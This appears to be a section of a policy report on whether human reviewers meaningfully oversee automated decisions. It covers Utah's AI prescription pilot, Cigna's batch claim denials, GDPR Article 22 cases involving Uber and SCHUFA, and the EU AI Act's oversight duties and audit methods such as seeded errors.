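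These limits also apply only to the version of the AI that the physicians reviewed. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that physicians have found it overly cautious. That may well help patients, but a less cautious system will probably make more wrong approvals, and the state can't tell how many from reviews of the old version. It could require full review again after any change that makes approval more likely.

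### What a weekly sample would catch

Sampling detects a sudden breakdown well but a low, steady error rate poorly. In an invented example, Nolla's AI writes 200 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 20 at random. The table shows the chance that the physician flags at least one error in a week.

| AI's true error rate | Physician catches every error | Physician catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 10% |
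| 5% | 64% | 40% |
| 20% | 99% | 88% |

If a software update made one prescription in five wrong, the physician would almost certainly notice within two weeks. But at an error rate of 1%, the physician would need to check 299 prescriptions, which would take 15 weeks, to have a 95% chance of flagging even one error. By then the AI would have written about 30 wrong prescriptions. If the physician caught only half of the errors in the prescriptions they checked, reaching the same chance would take 30 weeks, and the AI would have written about 60 wrong prescriptions.

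An audit's ability to detect errors depends on the number of cases reviewed, so a rule that sets only a percentage can be weak for a small service. If a company issues 100 prescriptions a month, a 10% audit covers ten. Even if 5% of all prescriptions were wrong, a physician who caught every error in the sample would have only a 40% chance of seeing one. Requiring a minimum number of cases would fix this with little extra work. The company could also check more of the riskier cases, such as patients who take several other medicines.

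### Measuring the reviewers

A high agreement rate can mean either that the AI is accurate or that the reviewers miss its errors. Suppose an AI gets 5% of its prescriptions wrong. If physicians catch every error, they will agree with it 95% of the time, and it will fail a 98% threshold. If they catch only a fifth of the errors, they will agree with it 99% of the time, and it will pass.

Doctronic's physician reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from what the AI had gathered, so even a careful reviewer could be wrong if information was missing. If a patient forgets to mention a kidney problem, the AI and the physician may both approve a drug that the patient should stop taking, and the state will record an agreement. In the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials considered requiring access to the patient's health record from an ordinary clinic, and pointed out that ordinary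 renewals often get only limited individual review too. That comparison is fair for judging whether the AI is worse than current practice, but it doesn't make the physicians' agreement better evidence that a renewal was safe.

If two physicians review each case, as the state describes for Nolla, their results can be used to estimate roughly how many errors both miss. Suppose the first flags eight wrong prescriptions and the second flags six, with four on both lists. The first physician therefore caught four of the second's six, or two-thirds. If they work separately and all errors are equally easy to spot, the first physician's eight are probably about two-thirds of all the errors, which puts the total at about 12. Together they found ten, so about two got past both. The true number would probably be higher, since neither physician can find an error that depends on something the patient left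 out.

The method works only if the physicians record their decisions before they see each other's, and it fails if they flag almost nothing. In that case, the state would need seeded tests to learn whether the AI made few errors or the physicians had stopped checking. Reviewers from outside the company would also help. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the office signed contracts in October with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test AI tools and report back. If physicians at one of those hospitals re-examined a random sample of approved renewals using the patients' full records, they could find errors that Doctronic's physicians could not see.

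## Laws that require a person to make the final decision

Utah lets an AI system prescribe while physicians check a shrinking share of its decisions. Other laws require a person to make the decision, no matter how much of the work software has done. American rules on refusing to pay for medical care do this, and European rules on decisions made "solely" by automated means do so in effect. Under both, a person's involvement can make an otherwise unlawful decision lawful, so companies have a reason to obtain that involvement as cheaply as possible.

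### Cigna's batch denials

Health insurers can refuse to pay for care that is not medically necessary. Many states require a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, to review the claim first. In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, handled these reviews for common, inexpensive tests.

Cigna kept a list of procedures and the diagnoses that would justify paying for each. Software compared every bill with the list, a process Cigna calls PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis." Cigna paid the claims that matched and put the rest into batches for a medical director to sign. A former Cigna doctor said that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on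 each.

At that speed, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending two minutes on each would have taken 10,000 hours, enough to occupy about 30 doctors full time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

The system saved money only if the review was quick. Former executives said that denying a claim in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of these tests, so Cigna had often just paid. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Opening each patient's file would have used up most or all of that saving. If regulators had required careful review, Cigna would probably have gone back to paying.

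### What Cigna said in reply

Cigna Healthcare (2023), the company's health benefits business, answered that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said the review happens after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care, and patients who used a doctor in Cigna's network should not receive a bill. In a longer statement, Cigna Healthcare added that it automatically pays 94% of PxDx claims and that a doctor's office can correct a wrong code and resubmit the claim. Becker's reports in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* that, according to the company, a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

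This correction is partly fair, because an unpaid vitamin D test is much less serious than a refused operation and many of the mismatches are probably billing mistakes. But the 94% figure covers claims that no doctor has to review, and the legal duty applies to the other 6%. A limit of 50 claims per batch also gives little protection if a doctor can sign a batch in ten seconds.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which Cigna and the patients suing it filed together, the company also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but offers no other. It says its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim." That description does not mention the patient's medical record. If the description is complete, the doctors had little more information than the software, and even a doctor who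 spent two minutes on a claim could have confirmed the mismatch but would rarely have found a reason to pay.

Nick van Terheyden's appeal shows how reading a patient's medical record can change the decision. Van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying that no earlier deficiency was on record. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna then paid.

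Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and nobody would review the other 285,000 again. A low number of successful appeals is therefore weak evidence that the first review was sound.

### What the lawsuit has settled so far

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors were the ones using the PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He reasoned that a director who merely "pushes the button" after an algorithm has decided has not made the decision that the plans promise.

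The ruling is important for what a human decision means, but the judge did not determine what Cigna's doctors did. At that stage, a judge assumes the patients' account is true and decides only whether it would amount to a violation.

The order also shows how hard it is for patients to prove that nobody reviewed their claims. Three of the six patients lost the right to challenge PxDx because a Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a distinctive letter, and that their files contained no such letter. The patients alleged that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence. All six lost their claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The case continues over whether Cigna breached its duty to plan members and competed unfairly.

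By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed that arguments over whether the case can go ahead as a class action finish in March 2027, and an earlier order set the trial for November 2027. The documents may well show what the doctors saw and how long they looked, but a verdict would come more than four and a half years after the news report.

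### What California's law lets regulators inspect

In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". That argument would not help it much under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which took effect in January 2025, because the law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that insurers use to review care. It also covers reviews done after treatment, such as those done with PxDx.

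California law already allowed only a physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. SB 1120 adds that software may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. The professional must decide by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances.

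This is the most useful part of the law because it specifies the information the reviewer must consider. A doctor who saw only two mismatched codes would seem to violate it, however long they looked. But the law sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload, so an insurer could give its doctors every file but too little time to read them.

Two state regulators enforce these rules. The Department of Managed Health Care oversees most of the state's managed care plans, and the Department of Insurance oversees other health insurers. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has similar rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that the federal government pays to cover many older and disabled Americans.

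| Regulator | What it receives routinely | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Managed Health Care | Written review policies, which it must approve | The software, sampled case files, staff and working systems |
| California Department of Insurance | Written review policies | The software, for audits and compliance reviews |
| CMS | Counts of decisions and appeals | Case files, during audits |

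An insurer's written policies must disclose how it uses and oversees its software. Regulators can easily collect these policies, but a policy that requires careful review is weak evidence that doctors review carefully. In its *Instructions for Utilization Review Policies and Procedures Filings*, the California Department of Insurance tells insurers to revise any wording that conflicts with the new law. An insurer could do that quickly without changing how its doctors work. The department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) mostly restates the law and explains the related federal ban on discrimination. In it, the department does not ask for reviewers' caseloads or how long their reviews take.

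Regulators can learn more from on-site surveys. Levy and Meyer (2026) write in *Department of Managed Health Care Update* that their department surveys each plan every three years. They were addressing dental plans, but the same legal power covers health plans generally. Surveyors review a statistical sample of case files, interview staff and watch demonstrations of the plan's systems. A demonstration could establish in minutes whether a reviewer's screen shows the patient's history or only a pair of codes.

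It may be harder to learn how long reviewers spend on each case. Plans get about 150 days' notice of a visit, enough time to improve current practice but not to change old files. A plan that doesn't track something the department asks for can submit a written explanation instead. Yet some insurers clearly can track reviewers' work. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled, and a regulator with that scorecard would have noticed right away that one doctor was denying about 60,000 claims a month. SB 1120 does not require insurers to keep or submit such counts, but it lets the department fine a plan for each violation, and a willful violation can be a crime.

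### Medicare Advantage and the test of redoing decisions

California's managed care department oversees only the financial solvency of Medicare Advantage plans, so patients in those plans depend on the federal rules. Before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another health professional with relevant expertise must review the case. Since 2024, CMS has also required plans to base these decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. Its guidance allows an algorithm to assist, but a plan may not stop paying for a nursing home stay merely because software predicted the patient would have recovered by then.

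Like California's, these rules specify who decides and on what information, but not how much time the person needs. CMS can check a sample of cases for a documented reason specific to the patient. That would expose a plan that uses the same sentence for every patient, but it would be less likely to expose a doctor who adds a plausible reason to a decision software has already made.

A better check is to decide a sample of cases again. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department reported on 250 requests for advance approval that 15 large Medicare Advantage companies had refused during one week in June 2019. Expert reviewers found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. This method doesn't depend on what the first reviewer claims to have done. It doesn't show whether software or a person caused each mistake, but it gives the regulator a figure that a plan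 can't improve by rewriting its policies.

### Article 22 and the "token gesture"

In Europe, the requirement for a human decision comes from data protection law and applies in any industry. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan or dismissing a worker would usually qualify. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorized by law, but these generally come with safeguards such as the right to contest the decision before a person.

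Because of the word "solely," a company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In 2018 guidelines, European data protection regulators said that human involvement counts only if it is meaningful "rather than just a token gesture." The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

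Under the guidelines, companies should also record, in their assessment of the risks to people's data, how far people are involved in a decision and at what stage. This record is useful evidence, but the company writes it and normally shares it only if a regulator asks. An official might not read it until someone complains.

### What persuaded the judges in Amsterdam

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud, and the drivers argued that a computer had in effect dismissed them. Uber answered that specialist staff in Kraków, Poland, had investigated each case, and the Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021.

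On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal came to the opposite conclusion, holding that Uber had not shown that the involvement of the staff in Kraków was much more than symbolic. Uber had not given the drivers a hearing before deactivating them or explained what qualifications or knowledge the staff had.

The court thus relied mainly on Uber's failure to provide evidence. Nobody produced a recording of an employee approving deactivations without reading them, and the staff may have been more careful than Uber showed. But only Uber could have described their work in detail, so it was reasonable to expect it to. The California patients were in a much weaker position, because every document they lacked weakened their own case.

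In a companion ruling, the court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to disclose how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" to allocate work. These scores are hard to contest because a driver who gets fewer good rides may not know that a score exists. The Uber drivers won their case but didn't immediately get the explanations they wanted. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully.

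### SCHUFA and decisions that follow the score

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision.

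The key evidence was the referring German court's finding that an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges did not need to know what a loan officer was thinking or how long the officer spent on the file. They also worried about a gap in protection, since the lender might be unable to explain the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to do so.

Many companies that sell scores make the same argument as SCHUFA, so the ruling matters well beyond lending. But it could count against good scores as well as bad reviews, because even conscientious loan officers would follow a score in almost all cases if it predicted repayment very well. This matters less under Article 22, which protects people from automated decisions whether or not they are accurate. Still, a regulator would need more than the refusal rate to tell whether the loan officers add anything.

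### The UK's 2025 test

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and rewrote the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Applying the test requires considering, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The act does not set a minimum review time or list qualifications for the reviewer, but ministers can specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

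The act also relaxes the rules on automated decisions that don't use sensitive data, such as health records. A company can generally make them if it tells people and lets them comment, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. People lose some protection, but companies also have less to gain from pretending that a person decided. A lender that openly automates its refusals and has a well-staffed appeals desk might treat applicants better than one that pays an employee to click on each refusal. That would depend on how many people appeal, and Cigna's estimate of 5% suggests that few would.

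### How often officials depart from a score

Governments have used scores for much longer than the recent wave of AI, and some have published how often their staff disagreed.

In May 2014, Poland's job centers began using a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles based on an interview. The profile determined what help a person could get, and people in the third profile could get very little. Staff could change a person's profile, but they did so for fewer than one in 100 of the people profiled in the system's early period, according to ministry figures that the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, published in 2015. Staff had little time, and some feared having to justify a change to their supervisors. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis of the profiling in 2018, and the government abolished the system in 2019.

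Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a person who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again, and the police use the estimate to decide on protection. A 2022 external audit by the consultancy Eticas reported that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of assessments. That figure predates VioGén 2, which the interior ministry introduced in 2025 and which dropped the lowest risk level.

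Both figures are consistent with officials simply accepting the computer's output, but neither proves that they did. As in Utah's pilots, high agreement may just mean that the system is accurate. The figures may also leave out some disagreement. VioGén let officers raise a score but not lower it, so an officer who thought a score was too high could not record the disagreement. In Poland, the staff entered the interview answers themselves. An employee who wanted a different profile could have recorded an ambiguous answer differently, and the figures would not have counted that as a change.

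The larger difficulty is that wrong scores may go unidentified. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is hard to prove in a particular case because it is often difficult or even impossible to identify what the unbiased decision would have been. Nobody can observe how a Polish jobseeker would have fared with a different profile. With VioGén, the outcome is only partly visible, because an officer who raises a score also triggers protection that may prevent the attack.

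Cigna's case is stronger evidence of a nominal review because ProPublica reported the low rate of disagreement alongside reviews of 1.2 seconds per claim, unopened files and a doctor who described clicking through batches. Any one of these might have an innocent explanation, but together they leave little room for medical judgment.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has the kind of evidence that is missing in Poland and Spain. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues compared these with the scores it should have displayed, and reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

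The fault acted as a large, unplanned seeded test, so the staff had no reason to be more careful than usual. They could also compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. They still followed some of the wrong scores, and the result may not hold for officials who see only the score or have much less time.

### Does requiring a person make bad systems acceptable?

In a well-known 2021 paper criticizing human oversight policies, Ben Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms. Some ban fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require meaningful human involvement. Green argues that all of them rely on people to catch bad recommendations, which people mostly cannot do.

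The second half of his argument is about politics. The natural response to an inaccurate or unfair algorithm is to fix it or stop using it, but a rule that a person must make the final decision gives the agency an easier option. It can concede that the algorithm has flaws and promise that its staff will correct them, while the vendor can say that its product only gives advice. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who followed the advice, although that official did not choose the system and may have had no time to question it.

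Cigna's case supports part of this, even though Cigna is a company rather than a government agency. A former official who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that the team thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone," and that Cigna's lawyers approved it. But the duty to involve a doctor did not make PxDx possible, because without it Cigna could have let the software deny the claims by itself. The patients would have been no better off. The signature did subtler harm, because a letter signed by a doctor, like the one Van Terheyden received, would lead most people to assume that a doctor had considered their case. People who assume that are probably less likely to appeal.

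One objection to Green is that people do sometimes catch errors, as they did in Allegheny County. Sterz, Baum and colleagues reached a similarly mixed view of the wider evidence. This weakens the claim that oversight never works, but Green's claim is about reliability, and a law usually applies to the busiest offices as well as the best ones. The objection is most convincing where staff have their own information and enough time to use it.

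Another reply is that these laws give people something to enforce. The Uber drivers won because Article 22 made the quality of Uber's human review a legal question. Without it, they would have needed another legal basis for making Uber explain itself. But the same case illustrates Green's worry, since one court accepted Uber's description of its review, and two years passed before another court asked for details.

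A defender could also argue that a flawed system with a weak reviewer may still be better than an unaided official. The medical trials make this plausible, since doctors with good software often did better despite missing some of its errors. But in that case the protection comes from the software's accuracy, so an agency should have to demonstrate it. Green's complaint is that an agency may never do so if it can point to a human reviewer instead.

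Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review before it starts using the algorithm. He does not want to remove people and leave the algorithms running. His requirements seem reasonable for decisions about benefits, policing or medical care, though they would be excessive for a system that sorts mail, and an agency determined to use an algorithm could commission a favorable study. They would also shift the burden of proof, as the Amsterdam appeal court did, but would do so before anyone had lost a job.

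An insurer could test fairly cheaply whether its medical directors catch wrongful denials. It could mix several hundred old denials that independent doctors later reversed with others that those doctors upheld, and have its medical directors review them at their normal pace. The share of wrongful denials they caught would be much better evidence of how well the review works than their signatures are.

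## The EU AI Act's human oversight duty and proposals for new rules

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. The EU's AI Act more broadly requires that people be able to oversee a "high-risk" AI system effectively, even if the system only advises the person who decides. High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits, as well as AI that keeps certain products safe. The oversight duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the EU has not yet settled how to test compliance.

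### What the provider and the deployer owe

Article 14 binds the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, decide not to use it in a particular case, override its outputs and stop it safely. This duty applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

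The provider can build human oversight measures into the system or tell the deployer (the organization that uses the system) which measures to put in place. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

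Laux and Ruschemeier point out that only the provider's article mentions automation bias, although the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and the work environment. They argue that a warning in the provider's manual is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Psychological evidence supports this, since telling Mackworth's observers to be attentive did not help them. Laux and Ruschemeier also think deployers have to address the bias, but that depends on reading the two articles together, which a court might not do.

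A provider that fears a fine could also overcorrect and design a system that encourages overseers to doubt too many correct outputs. The deployer would bear most of the consequences.

### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorized people have separately verified and confirmed it.

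The second person helps less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose one officer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If two officers err independently, both will confirm 4%. But if one false match in ten is a lookalike that would fool anybody, and each officer still confirms 20% overall, both will confirm about 11%.

An inspector can easily check that two people took part, because the Act requires the system's logs to identify them. The Act does not require the logs to record how long each person looked or whether the second person saw the first one's answer, although either would be useful evidence of whether they worked separately.

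The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

### One system from design to use

A guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, includes the example of software that proposes how much aid a family should receive. A public official then decides the amount. The table shows how the Act applies to such a system. "Authority" in the table means the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the rules on products and AI systems.

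| Point | What happens to oversight | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The provider decides whether the software is high-risk | The provider, under the authority's supervision |
| Design | The provider builds the override controls and writes the instructions | The provider |
| Before sale | The provider assesses the software against Article 14 and signs a declaration | The provider |
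| Before first use | The benefits agency assigns and trains officials, and describes the oversight in an impact assessment | The agency, which notifies the authority of the results |
| In use | Officials accept or change the proposed amounts | The agency, while the provider monitors the software's performance |
| After a complaint or incident | The authority can demand documents and logs | The authority |

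The authority may learn of the oversight plan before anyone uses the software, but nobody outside the two organizations has to observe an official reviewing a case. The self-assessment before sale is a legal procedure called internal control. The alternative is an assessment by a notified body, an independent organization that a government has approved to do this. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) describes both routes.

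Of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, notified bodies currently cover only biometric systems, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. A biometrics provider can instead assess its own system if it has fully applied official standards. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the product's own assessment, which may involve an outside body.

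Self-assessment is a reasonable way to check that a stop button works, since an authority can test the button later. It is less suitable for showing that officials will notice a wrong amount, because the provider may never meet the officials who use its software and has a commercial reason to assume they are competent.

### Adding a reviewer does not lower the risk category

In the United States, clinical software can avoid device review partly because a clinician can check its advice. The European Commission rejected a similar approach in draft guidelines published in May 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the draft, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because a reviewer doesn't change the system's intended purpose. Once a system is classified as high-risk, the provider needs a reviewer to comply.

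The Act exempts some systems in sensitive areas if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A person's role can help show that the task is preparatory. But a provider cannot claim the exemption "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", according to the draft quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). Bauer reads the draft as also keeping a system high-risk if the person reviewing its output cannot in fact overturn it.

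This position is sensible, because otherwise a provider could avoid the oversight requirements by promising oversight. Its weakness is that providers classify their own systems. A provider that claims the exemption has to document its reasoning, and the authority can ask to see it. If the authority doesn't ask, it may not discover that a "preparatory" score determines the outcome in nearly every case, as SCHUFA's did for the lender.

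The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are also not binding. The Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft covers only classification, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on what high-risk systems and their deployers must do.

### The new dates and the missing standards

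The July amendments postponed the main duties. Most high-risk systems in sensitive areas, including the aid software, were originally due to comply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists the compliance dates as December 2, 2027 for these systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Systems already on the market by then can stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. Under the amendments, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units. A recruiter could therefore buy an old model of hiring software in 2029 that the provider has never assessed against Article 14. AI companies update their products often, which should limit this, but they will have a reason to describe their updates as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply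 by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

The EU blamed the delay partly on late technical standards. These matter because the law presumes that a provider complies with a requirement if it follows the official standard for it. Most providers will probably produce whatever evidence the standard requires, which could be a training certificate or a rate of caught errors measured through testing.

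The relevant draft standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. AESIA listed it as still in development in December 2025. On November 27, 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Outsiders have good reason to want to see this work, because the choice between a certificate and a test could decide what Article 14 means in practice.

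The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organizations that provide or use AI must now support their employees' understanding of it but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of understanding. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence, so deployers will need some way to show that their overseers have it.

### Testing one requirement with a checklist and an experiment

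Buscemi and colleagues translated the Act's requirements into methods an assessor could use. They labeled each method either a control, which examines processes and safeguards, or a test, which measures performance. Five of the seven methods they list for technical robustness are tests, but all seven for human agency and oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over and that the system keeps tamper-evident logs. The list isn't meant to be exhaustive, but it suggests that the usual sources on auditing give much more guidance on testing software than on testing the people who oversee it.

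In a position paper, Langer and colleagues compare checklists with trials but test neither on a real system. They observe that a checklist could be extended almost without end, for example by adding the skills an overseer needs or the longest time anyone may spend on oversight.

This example, with invented figures, shows how an agency might check the requirement on automation bias both ways. The agency has 20 officials reviewing proposed aid amounts, and an hour of anyone's time costs €50.

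| | Checklist | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Method | An auditor reads the training records, tries the override control and interviews each official for 15 minutes | Each official reviews 60 fictional applications, six of which have a wrong amount |
| Time | 8 hours for the auditor's other work and 5 hours of interviews | 200 hours of reviewing at 10 minutes per case, and 100 hours of design and analysis |
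| Cost | €650, plus the officials' own time in interviews | €15,000 |
| Result | All 20 officials have had the training and know about the bias | The officials catch 72 of the 120 errors, or 60% |

With 120 planted errors, the agency could estimate that its officials catch between about 51% and 69% of errors like these. The range would be wider if a few officials missed most of them. If the agency handles 10,000 applications a year and the software gets 3% of them wrong, a catch rate of 60% means that about 120 families a year receive the wrong amount, which the checklist would not have revealed.

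But a one-day experiment makes officials more careful than usual. It can't show how they will behave after the software has been right for six months, or whether they will hesitate to override it because a supervisor dislikes overrides, as some staff in Poland's job centers did. It also measures only the kinds of errors that its designers thought to plant.

An auditor using the checklist would catch some things that the experiment misses. The auditor could find that nobody trained the people who fill in for officials on vacation, or that the agency has hired five people since the last test.

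Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money, but in this example the checklist result is clear and still misleading. It would be better to require an experiment whenever a system makes many decisions or an error could do serious harm, and to use checklists between experiments. They also ask how often to repeat the tests, since a software update or a change of staff can make old results obsolete.

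Some oversight failures are hard to score because people disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider treats a selection rate for any group below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of unfairness. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold. The overseer might still reasonably judge the selection fair, and with so few candidates, picking one more woman would make the rates equal. A seeded test works much better for an arithmetic error in an aid application than for a disputed judgment like this one.

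Repeating the work as an experiment would probably be too slow and expensive for an authority investigating after the fact. Laux and Ruschemeier expect the authority to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and records, including when overseers approved each decision. Those times would have been enough to raise suspicion at Cigna. Investigators can use them to identify reviewers who spend two seconds on a case, but can't tell from them whether someone who spends two minutes is paying attention.

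### Spain's forced errors

AESIA's guide, which is not binding, recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode into their systems. Much like a seeded test, this mode deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether its staff notice. In the aid example, the software proposes an amount that doesn't fit the family's income and needs, and the official has to spot it, mark it as wrong and enter the right range. In another, the software proposes an unsuitable insulin dose and a doctor has to correct it.

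The guide restricts this mode to test environments, because a planted error in live use could become a real one. That is clearly right for insulin but seems too cautious for aid applications, which take time to process. An agency could add a fictional family to an official's ordinary caseload, without saying which case it is, and remove it before paying any money.

The larger problem is that the guide's list of compliance documents includes no record of how many errors anyone caught. The list has 32 items that a provider or deployer might prepare, all of them manuals, requirements or descriptions of procedures. The only item on forced errors is a manual describing the function, so an agency could assemble the whole list without ever switching the function on.

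Two other AESIA recommendations would produce better evidence. One is that systems record both what the software proposed and what the person finally did, so that an authority could calculate an override rate. The other is that deployers evaluate whether staff have absorbed their training. An agency that added its forced-error results to these records would have a much stronger case than the list of manuals provides.

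For high-risk uses, the guide usually recommends that a person validate every action, even at high volume, where it acknowledges that this is often impossible. A deployer that follows this recommendation without hiring more staff could end up with very quick reviews, and the guide sets no limit on cases per reviewer.

### American rules and the planned Manchester Compact

Some American measures apply human oversight rules across many industries or agencies, unlike Markey's announced bill on remote assistance. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 for federal agencies. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 7 the same year, which covers employers that use software to discipline or fire workers.

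The British plan is at a much earlier stage. On November 30, 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office published "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI", in which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree on that principle. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact".

| | What it requires of people | Status | Who verifies | Penalty |
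|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Overseers who can understand, override and stop the system | Binding, but main duties start in December 2027 | The provider and deployer, then national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | "Human oversight, intervention, and accountability" suited to the use | Issued in April 2025 as binding policy for federal agencies | The agency itself, which reports to the budget office | No fine, but the agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply |
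| California's SB 7 | No relying "solely" on software to discipline or fire a worker | Vetoed in October 2025 | The state's Labor Commissioner | $500 per violation |
| Manchester Compact | Human oversight, in terms still to be negotiated | Planned international agreement | Undecided, though the plan includes independent checks | None announced |

The federal memorandum has the most direct sanction for a missing fallback, because an agency that cannot meet the conditions must switch the system off. It also requires testing before deployment and operator training. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement, so the sanction depends on officials' willingness to stop their colleagues' projects.

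SB 7 was more specific about the reviewer's work. If an employer relied mainly on the software's output, a person would have had to review that output and gather other relevant information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. An inspector could have asked to see that material. The penalty was weak, though. If a proper review took five hours at $60 an hour, it would cost $300, while an employer with a one-in-ten chance of being caught would expect to pay only $50 for skipping it. Lawsuits and bad publicity might have added to the deterrent.

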